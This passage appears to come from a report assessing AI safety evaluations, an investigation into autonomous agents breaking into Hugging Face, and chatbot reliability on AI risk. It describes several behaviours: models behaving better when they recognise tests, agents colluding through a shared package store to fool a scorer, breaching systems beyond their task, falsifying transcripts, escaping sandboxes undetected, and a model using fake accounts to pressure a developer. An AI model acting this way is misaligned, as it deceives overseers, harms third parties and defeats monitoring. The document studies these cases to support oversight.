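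There is some direct evidence that recognition changes behaviour. In one environment designed to tempt agents to cheat, peralice added a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls these results tentative. If Fable 5.2 had already recognised some of the tests without the extra line, its cheating rate in the tests it did not recognise would be above 34 percent. Recognition might also partly explain its low score on Gray Swan's tracker.

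Tests can also make models look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and true and false descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. The gaps between tests and real work were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose.

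These two findings conflict less than they seem to. The line that peralice added told the model both that it was being tested and that the benchmark measured its behaviour. A model that knows testers are watching for cheating can avoid cheating, while one that wrongly thinks they are measuring speed may ignore a warning that it would follow in real use.

Developers don't yet publish enough for the regulator to correct for this. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

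Models can also mistake real situations for tests. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a security puzzle on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the puzzle and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

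Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated versions of the test to find out why. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that nothing is real. Otherwise, a developer might dismiss a failed test because the model thought its actions were harmless, even though the same belief had just led to attacks on real people.

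XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test. Running the same test again wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both explanations predict that the newer models will pass.

### More realistic tests

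Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* starts with recent conversations from which the developer has removed identifying details, and has the new model write the next reply. OpenAI tried a version that outsiders could copy, using about 100,000 public conversations. It scored the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the rates with its best estimates for real use.

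Sampling ordinary conversations works best for finding fairly common problems. If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, a sample of 100,000 has about a 90 percent chance of containing no case of it. Ordinary conversations also give a model few chances to do serious damage, so even a large sample might not show how it would behave with control of a bank's computers.

Researchers can write realistic scenarios for such cases, but they then need to show that models can't tell the scenarios from real use. Ivanov, who designs these tests, says it's acceptable for a model to suspect a test all the time, as long as it can't tell tests from real use. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* objects that checking this requires data from real use, which testers don't have for a new model in dangerous situations. They have to assume that whatever fooled the model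 in safe situations would also fool it in dangerous ones.

However, even a partial improvement is valuable. If unsafe models recognised 20 percent of tests instead of 90 percent, a pass would lower the regulator's estimate from 20 to about 10 percent.

### Monitoring real use

Developers can also watch what models do after release, when there is no test to recognise. Zhang's team examined 8,600 real coding sessions. In the public set, agents seriously overstated their success in 1.8 percent of sessions, compared with 0.1 percent in sessions from Transluce, the research organisation where Zhang works. So there may be no single rate for real use, since people give agents different work and supervise them differently. Zhang also warns against comparing models on these data, because each model handled a different set of tasks.

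Monitoring comes too late to inform the decision to release a model, and it can only count what the monitor detects. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December post, found that many properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening.

In one AISI experiment, models tried to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which a model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of its runs, so about 16 percent of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated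 actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards.

Monitoring is still useful, especially against misbehaviour that takes many steps. But a model that can recognise tests may also notice monitoring. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when it told them they were being monitored.

### Repeated tests by several bodies

A regulator who distrusts one result can ask for more tests. If unsafe models never recognised tests, three independent passes would lower her estimate of the probability that the model is unsafe from 20 percent to less than 1 percent. If they recognised 90 percent of tests, three passes would lower it only to 19 percent, and ten to about 17 percent. She would need about 36 passes to lower it as much as one pass on the more realistic test, which unsafe models recognise only 20 percent of the time. These figures assume that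 recognising one test doesn't make a model more likely to recognise the next. If the tests share a feature that lets models recognise them, the extra passes may provide no further evidence.

Repeating a test does more to correct other errors, such as an odd choice of tasks or a biased judge, as long as the testers don't all make the same errors. A government institute, a nonprofit and a company would therefore learn more if each wrote its own tasks and chose a different judge. They would have to repeat the work often, because new models soon make old results out of date. Disagreement between their results would also be useful, because it can show, as it did for Opus 5.5, that a model's behaviour depends heavily on the task.

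## How reliable is an incident investigation that depends on AI?

A safety test can cause an incident. On 7 July 2026, OpenAI restarted a series of cybersecurity tests using a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each agent must break into a practice program through one particular flaw. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

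Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found they could use a shared store of software packages as a message board, and hundreds of them began working together to fool the program that scored the test. On the weekend of 11 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face, looking for clues, and copied private data and code. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack.

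These three researchers came from outside OpenAI and published their report on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. They couldn't have read all the records in that time, so AI systems read most of them. How much to trust the results depends on what the AI did and how well people checked its work.

### How the story changed

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to a system of autonomous AI agents, but the company could not identify the model behind them. Hugging Face had used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and they reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. It had first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can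 download, and ran it on its own computers.

OpenAI found the connection on 20 July, when staff investigating an alert about their own network came across Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that they learned Hugging Face had already done so. The two companies then found that the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account appeared in both investigations. Two unrelated break-ins would almost never have all of this in common, so it was very strong evidence that they were connected. People could also compare the records directly, without trusting an AI's summary. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, an admission against its own interest.

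The rest of that announcement had weaker support. OpenAI wrote that "all evidence" suggested the models were fixated on solving the test, though it had made the connection only the day before. It also wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which could easily mislead a reader. The alert came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had ended the attack and three days after Hugging Face had told the public. According to OpenAI's August report, later activity on OpenAI's own network triggered the alert.

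On 28 July, OpenAI added to its announcement that the more capable of the two models, which it had called "pre-release", was a research prototype it never meant to release. It also said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. That statement was accurate, but it covered only Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI disclosed that a relative of its next model, Astra, had broken into parts of OpenAI's own network on 19 July, using material that earlier agents had left behind.

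On 29 July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". The article relied on a technical account from Hugging Face, which had logs of what the agents did on its servers, while OpenAI held the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues later examined that reasoning and found that agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

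OpenAI's August report also dated the start of the incident two months earlier. Agents had begun leaving messages for one another in May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around then. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the software store as a message board, and decided they didn't need to stop the test. In early July the store crashed, and staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store and restarted the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed warnings. A reader who stopped following the news in July would have known who was responsible, but not that OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent the attack.

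### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files.

The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators found that it had, because impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat.

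OpenAI also set the dates the investigation would cover, from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the investigation as covering only 7 to 13 July. Either way, the investigation left out the messages in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, and how well the company had responded. The evidence of missed warnings therefore comes only from OpenAI's own account, which the investigators did not see before publication and did not check.

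OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report. It allowed 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators' private report to the company had more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the others. They state at the top of the published report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers know which investigators vouch for this but can't check it themselves.

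The investigators could not use the model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident and told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could read what the agents had done, but they couldn't rerun the test with one detail changed. For example, they couldn't give the same model only solvable tasks to see whether it still joined the message board.

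### What the analysis agents got wrong

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If the average was 3 million, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about a century of full-time work to finish all 1,300. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol instead, and spent about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI gave them. Safety filters interfered with the analysis, as they had for Hugging Face, but OpenAI could switch the filters off for the investigators.

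The investigators started by having the model search every transcript for one kind of behaviour at a time, such as attempts to deceive people, and rate each example from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the top-rated examples and some random ones, looked further into the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read these reports and a small number of the original passages. They ran twelve such searches on the full set. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators didn't have time to make much use of some of the results.

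The investigators caught a number of mistakes, some of them late. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the agents' tampering with their own transcripts, which the investigators discovered only in follow-up work. They expect other errors remain. They thought a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes they found.

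GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's report didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission, even though those agents were involved themselves and had no authority to approve it.

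A slant like this gives more reason to doubt reassuring findings than damaging ones, just as a financial interest gives more reason to doubt an expert's reassurance than her warning. The investigators suspected a different slant in descriptions of the agents' teamwork. Those descriptions may have made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

The investigators also had no protection against an analysis agent that deliberately misled them. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were asking a model to report on other copies of itself. Those copies had knowingly taken part in forbidden activity, and the investigators worried that reading about it might prompt an analysis agent to collude as well. They didn't notice any lies, but they weren't confident that they would have.

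A model from another company could have reread a sample of the transcripts. It would have been less likely to make the same mistakes as GPT-5.6 Sol, and people could have checked the transcripts on which the two models disagreed. OpenAI might have refused to let another company's model read its confidential records, but Hugging Face showed that investigators can run a downloadable model without sending data anywhere. Even if that model were weaker, it could still be a useful second reader if it made different mistakes.

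### Were the records complete and genuine?

Even a perfect analyst would have reached wrong conclusions from the records OpenAI first supplied. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and later had about 285, most of which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They asked for a broader set but offered to proceed without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted because collecting everything would have taken much longer.

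On their second visit, the investigators tested how much was missing. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and had an analysis agent look for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the analysis agent found the transcripts for only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and found the transcripts for a quarter. It then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time OpenAI had selected the transcripts with a simple text search for agents that had used the message board.

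The investigators repeated the test on this larger set with 100 new messages. The analysis agent found the exact action that produced 93 of them and the likely author of another six, but it could not trace the last one. If 5 percent of all messages had come from agents outside the set, a sample of 100 would include one or none only about 4 percent of the time. The result supports the investigators' conclusion that agents in the set wrote more than 95 percent of the messages. Because many transcripts had gaps or ended early, the investigators estimated that they could see only a little over 90 percent of the activity.

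An analysis agent did this tracing, but a person can easily check its matches by opening the transcript it names and looking for the message.

The agents also had reason to falsify the records, because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check their transcripts for cheating. The investigators found falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts. All of these were small, obvious experiments, but skilful tampering would have been harder to spot. The investigators argued that if agents had managed something far more ambitious, some cases of middling skill would probably have turned up too. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on agents having improved gradually and left their practice attempts in the records.

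OpenAI seems to contradict this finding, reporting that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its scoring programs and monitors use. That statement may not cover these tests, because it appears in a passage about the models' training. Alternatively, OpenAI's monitors may use different logs from the transcripts that the investigators received. The two reports came out on the same day, and neither settles the question.

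The investigators could test one part of their work against known answers. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so analysis agents helped estimate them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. The investigators hid about 139,000 of these known times, one at a time, and estimated each from the others. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 percent were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test was also easier than the real task because known times tend to cluster. OpenAI separately supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were within a few minutes.

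### What a spot check can prove

Spot checks can put an upper bound on an analysis agent's likely error rate. Suppose investigators pick 100 of its statements at random, compare each with the transcripts, and find no mistakes. If the share of wrong statements is *e*, the chance of this result is (1 − *e*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *e* is about 3 percent. The investigators can therefore be fairly confident that less than about 3 percent of the statements are wrong. If *n* checks find no mistakes, the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*.

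This calculation assumes that the checker notices every error. If she notices only a share *d* of them, the limit rises to about 3/(*n* × *d*).

| Random checks, all clean | Checker notices every error | Notices half | Notices one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 30% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 3% |

A checker may well miss half the errors in work like this. Wijk and colleagues found that messages and reasoning were hard to interpret without a lot of context. For a long time they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and they learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. If a checker can't see a certain kind of error, further checks won't catch it. For example, if an agent has falsified a transcript, an accurate summary of that transcript will pass every comparison with it.

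The checks also have to be random. Analysis agents selected most of the passages the investigators read, though the investigators also read some random ones. An analysis agent could hide something by leaving it out of its selection, even if every passage it selected was accurate. People can guard against this by choosing transcripts at random and reading long stretches themselves before they look at the AI's summary.

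An error rate below 3 percent may also be too high for a finding that depends on one event. If 2 percent of a report's 1,000 statements are wrong, its most important claim could be among the 20 errors. Investigators should therefore check each major conclusion separately and a random sample of the remaining statements.

### Which findings depend most on AI?

The findings about this incident depend on AI analysis to very different degrees.

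| Finding | Main evidence | Dependence on AI analysis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Matching credentials, server name and storage account in two companies' investigations | Low |
| About 1,200 agents used the message board | A simple text search that others could repeat | Low |
| Agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files | Text patterns, written with AI help, that others could repeat | Moderate |
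| Some agents knew the attack went beyond their task | Quotations that people can read, found with AI help | Moderate |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | AI classification of transcripts | High |
| Most agents mainly wanted to understand the scoring program | AI judgements of 100 agents' reasoning | Very high |
| No agent tried to warn people | An AI search that found no such attempt | Very high |

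The dates of the attack are well supported too, because Hugging Face's records and OpenAI's transcripts both show the agents losing access on 13 July. Different companies kept these records, and different AI models analysed them. But the outside investigators relied on the two companies' timelines for the technical steps of the break-in, so their report adds little independent evidence about them.

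OpenAI says the agents were trying to steal solutions to their tasks, but the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. The difference matters because tricking the scoring program could let an agent cheat on all its tasks, rather than only the one whose solution it stole.

The investigators based their explanation partly on 100 agents that had joined the attack in its busiest hour. AI analysis agents classed 97 of these as interested in the scoring program and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' work. They judged the scoring program to be the main motive for about 60 and solutions or other agents' work for about 30. Since most agents were classed as having both motives, the result depends on which one the AI judged to be the main one, and 15 misjudgements in the same direction would have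 made the two groups equal. The investigators had no time to inspect these judgements closely. They also had a simpler argument that many agents were already sure their tasks had no solution, so searching for solutions would have made little sense. Their explanation is more plausible than OpenAI's, but the percentages add little support for it.

The number of agents that knew they were doing wrong is also uncertain. The quotations show that some did, but the investigators based the word "often" on searches of 10 to 30 transcripts and gave no rate.

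The search for agents that warned humans found between three and six that briefly considered alerting someone, and none that did. If the search had missed one that tried, nobody would know. The searches also found only a few weak examples of serious attempts to deceive people, and could have missed others in the same way. The bias of the analysis agents matters most here, because an agent that explains away deception will report little of it.

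OpenAI's report relies on similar methods. The company reviewed the reasoning from millions of training and test runs, far more than its staff could have read, and concluded that cheating had increased during the main model's training. The report gives no error rate for these reviews. The outside investigators described their analysis agents' mistakes at length, so readers can tell which of their findings to doubt, though this may make their report look less reliable than OpenAI's.

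### Was the investigation independent?

The outside report's title calls the investigation independent, but there are good reasons to object to that word. OpenAI chose the period covered, supplied the records, and provided both the AI model that analysed them and the credits to run it. It also commented on several drafts and could remove confidential material. After receiving its comments, the investigators corrected errors and also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

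METR's work depends on good relationships with the companies it examines, as Wijk and colleagues explain in a footnote. They knew that a report that was too unwelcome might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident. They write that such considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims. This is a reason to think the report may be gentler than the evidence warrants, and to give more weight to its criticisms than to its praise of OpenAI's openness.

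The investigators can reply that METR took no payment apart from the credits, and that they reached conclusions OpenAI had not. They reported that agents had knowingly gone beyond their task and falsified parts of their transcripts, and they disputed the company's account of the agents' motives. They also got better evidence by objecting to what they had. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. If the investigators had stopped after the second visit, their evidence would have covered well under half of the relevant activity, and they would not have known about the falsified entries.

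The strongest reason to worry about partial access is that it can reassure people about matters no outsider has examined. Someone who hears that independent experts investigated the incident may assume they checked whether OpenAI ignored warnings or whether its new safeguards would work, but they checked neither. It would be more exact to say that outside researchers reached their own conclusions about the agents' behaviour, using records and tools that OpenAI supplied.

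The investigators had no power to demand records, unlike the official bodies some people want to set up for such cases. If the investigators had refused OpenAI's terms, the public would probably have had to rely on OpenAI's account of why its agents attacked another company.

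## How accurately do chatbots inform people about AI risk?

Few legislators and even fewer voters will read the outside investigators' report on the attack on Hugging Face. Many will instead ask a chatbot what happened and get a short answer, which may leave out the limits that OpenAI placed on the investigation. Researchers have measured how often chatbots distort news stories and scientific papers, and more recently they have studied what chatbots tell people about AI and the companies that make it.

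### Two studies from 2025

Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions in May and June 2025. The BBC led the project with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists reviewed 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them.

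In its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU said that assistants do this "45% of the time", which overstates the finding. The most common problem was poor sourcing, such as a link to a page that didn't support the answer, and an answer with a bad link can still be true. Journalists found significant problems with accuracy in 20 percent of answers. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since they compete with chatbots for readers and want regulators to act.

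Chatbots did worst on stories in which the facts kept changing. Not counting sourcing problems, journalists found a significant problem in 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47 percent of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. The facts in news about AI incidents often change too. For example, OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack changed several times in six weeks. Chatbots were getting better, however. In the BBC's part of the research, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 percent in an earlier round to 37 percent.

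*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts to see whether the summaries broadened the conclusions. A summary could do this by turning "most patients in the trial" into "patients", changing a result from the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 broadened conclusions in 26 to 73 percent of cases, while summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies made broad conclusions more common.

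The paper also states that AI summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than human ones to contain broad generalisations. That figure is a ratio of odds (4.85), not of probabilities. If 20 percent of human summaries contained a broad generalisation, that ratio would mean about 55 percent of AI summaries did, which is less than three times as many. The researchers also did not assess whether the evidence justified the broader wording, so some of the changes may have been harmless.

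### Do newer models still overstate their sources?

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied a similar problem in newer systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. They used AI to extract each report's main conclusions and compare them with all the documents that the report cited. An AI judge then gave each conclusion a score from 1, for a faithful one, to 5. The researchers counted a score of 3 or more as a material overstatement. These are the results for one set of research questions:

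| System | Faithful | Slightly overstated | Materially overstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 36% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 37% | 34% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19% | 29% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14% | 27% | 60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 2% | 5% | 93% |

The judge seems to have been too strict. A human annotator agreed with only 62 percent of its findings that a conclusion was materially overstated. If that share held for every system, the figure for Opus 5.5 would fall from 52 to about 32 percent, not counting any cases the judge missed. That would still be a high rate for someone who plans to base a decision on the report.

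Hallucinations, in which a model invents or garbles information, were much rarer. For each of these five systems, under 2 percent of conclusions got the worst score, which covers pure invention. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro neither invented nor distorted anything in 75 answers about papers on microbes and cancer. In both studies, the models had sources to work from, so these rates may not apply to a chatbot that answers from memory.

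The overstated conclusions were usually based on real findings. Some combined several results that nobody had tested together, and others applied a finding beyond the conditions of the experiment or presented an open question as settled. Asking which of two approaches was more promising tended to make the overstatement worse, because it pushed the system to choose one and leave out the qualifications.

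One reason for the overstatement is that the systems open few of the pages they cite. Luna opened 19 percent and Sonnet 5 only 2 percent. They relied mostly on extracts in the search results, which seldom include qualifications. Even a paper's abstract may mislead a model. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), which studied a single model, found that in some fields the model judged the main result to be stronger from the abstract than from the paper's discussion section.

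Singha Roy and colleagues then gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of their sources and told them to match each claim to the strength of the evidence. The share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29 to 12 percent for Luna and from 61 to 25 percent for Sonnet 5. Either step alone helped much less. Anyone can take both steps by uploading a report to a chatbot and including the same instruction.

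### What do chatbots say about AI risk?

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. An earlier survey had asked 1,321 AI researchers the same question.

| Who answered | Median | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 241 AI models | 10% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
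| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 0% to 70% |

Someone who asks for a single number will therefore probably get an answer of about 10 percent, whichever chatbot she uses. This is a fair summary of the researchers' answers, since it lies between their median and their average, which is 16 percent. But she might mistake agreement among chatbots for agreement among experts. A legislator who would act only if the risk were above 20 percent could think the question was settled, even though many researchers' estimates are far from 10 percent.

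Kauk's instructions required a single best estimate and a range in a fixed format. Kauk did not test ordinary conversations, in which a chatbot might explain that experts disagree. The models may also have been repeating what people had written, since 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Estimates rose with the price of the model, from about 7 percent for the cheapest to 13 percent for the most expensive. Price is only a rough guide to ability, so this is weak evidence that better-informed models give higher risk estimates.

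Nobody can yet check such a forecast. Researchers could more easily test what chatbots say about past events, such as whether OpenAI missed warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. No one seems to have published an audit of how accurately chatbots describe AI incidents or safety tests. The closest evidence comes from studies of how chatbots treat the companies that built them.

### What do they say about their own makers?

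Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, gave 21 models from seven companies 206 news stories that each reflected badly on one of those companies. They asked the models questions such as whether a story was a reason to regulate the company more. AI judges then scored how favourable each answer was to the company, without knowing which model had written it.

The researchers compared each model's answers about its maker with other models' answers about the same stories, and with its own answers about other companies. They did this because one company's scandals may be milder than another's, and some models may describe every company more favourably. On a scale where 1 means total partiality, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. These scores are equivalent to about 0.6 of a point on the judges' five-point scale for xAI and 0.1 for OpenAI. The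 researchers found no evidence of partiality in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. At each of the other four companies, the newest model was the least partial.

One of the most biased answers came from Grok 4.3, a model from xAI, the company Elon Musk runs. A user asked how to respond to the news that Grok had consulted Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. Grok advised the user to change nothing and praised xAI's "transparency and speed of response". A reader could notice the bias there, but most of the effect was too small to see in a single answer. The study does not establish whether any company intended it.

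A chatbot can also slant a summary without saying anything false. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had users ask for research papers that would help them choose between an interesting job and a better-paid but duller one. One relevant paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job. Claude Fable 5 cited this paper in 50 percent of its answers when Anthropic was offering the duller job, but in only 15 percent when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper also supported changing jobs more strongly when the offer came from Anthropic.

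OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Claude, because the researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models, which made them more likely to find Claude's biases. Fable 5 also often mentioned a possible conflict of interest when the offer came from Anthropic, while most other models almost never did.

A user can test for this kind of bias by swapping the company names and asking again in a new conversation, or by asking a rival's chatbot. As with human experts, a chatbot's criticism of its maker deserves more weight than its defence.

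### When everyone asks the same model

When millions of people ask the same chatbot a question, they are all relying on one source. Suppose nine committee members each get a fact about AI from a different source, each source is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that most of the committee is wrong is less than 0.1 percent. If all nine instead get the same answer from one chatbot that is also wrong 10 percent of the time, that chance rises to 10 percent. Each member is equally reliable in both cases, but in the second they can't correct one another because they all make the same errors.

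Chatbots don't always give the same answer twice. Kauk asked each model the question five times, and the average of the five estimates was more stable than a single estimate. But asking again doesn't correct a bias the model acquired in training.

Asking a second chatbot may expose a figure that the first one invented, but the second may leave out the same caveat. In the study of papers on microbes and cancer, two smaller models made a few distorted statements, none of which overlapped, but they tended to omit the same information.

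Different chatbots may also rely on the same poor websites. NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites, asked seven chatbots about the 2026 US elections. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48 percent of the 168 answers cited political sites that imitate local newspapers, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. An industry group or a campaign against AI could set up similar sites about AI risk.

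*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper et al., 2026) warns that feedback between people and AI systems can narrow the range of ideas available to both. For example, journalists might ask chatbots how likely extinction is, get an answer of about 10 percent, and publish it. Developers would then train new models on those articles, and the figure would look better supported with each round of training, though nobody had found new evidence.

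Having so many people rely on one model also makes it easier to spread corrections. If somebody notices an error and the developer chooses to fix it, the fix reaches everyone who asks afterwards, whereas many readers of a newspaper story never see a later correction.

### How easily can AI change people's minds?

A chatbot's errors matter more if people believe them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the humans chose their topics, researched them in advance and could win £1,000. AI was also more than three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at raising real money for Save the Children.

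The AI's advantage over human experts seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length. But a long list of facts can be selective, and few people check it during a conversation. If an AI can argue for a false claim as convincingly as for a true one, the fact that it convinced someone is little evidence that the claim is true, and that person has to judge the facts it provided.

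These experiments used AI to try to persuade people. A slight bias in favour of a chatbot's maker across many ordinary answers may change far fewer minds, though even a small shift in opinion could decide a close vote. The larger danger is probably a chatbot that a company or campaign group sets up to argue its case.

### Can chatbots correct false beliefs?

The same ability to supply facts quickly can help people who are mistaken. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to those reasons in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated nearly all true.

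A conversation like this might help the voter in the earlier hospital example, who came to believe that AI agents often steal medical files. A chatbot could ask where she got the idea, separate the two incidents she had confused, and show her the report on each. This would work only if good reports existed. If the company's two pages were the only account, the chatbot could not tell her about the deleted backups.

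Chatbots also handle some falsehoods better than search engines do. The broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. NewsGuard has some commercial interest in finding that chatbots are unreliable, which makes this result more convincing.

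These successes may not carry over to a new AI incident. By the time a conspiracy theory or propaganda claim is well known, journalists and researchers have usually rebutted it, so a chatbot can draw on their work. In the first days after an incident, a chatbot may find only the company's statement and some speculation.

### Can AI check claims?

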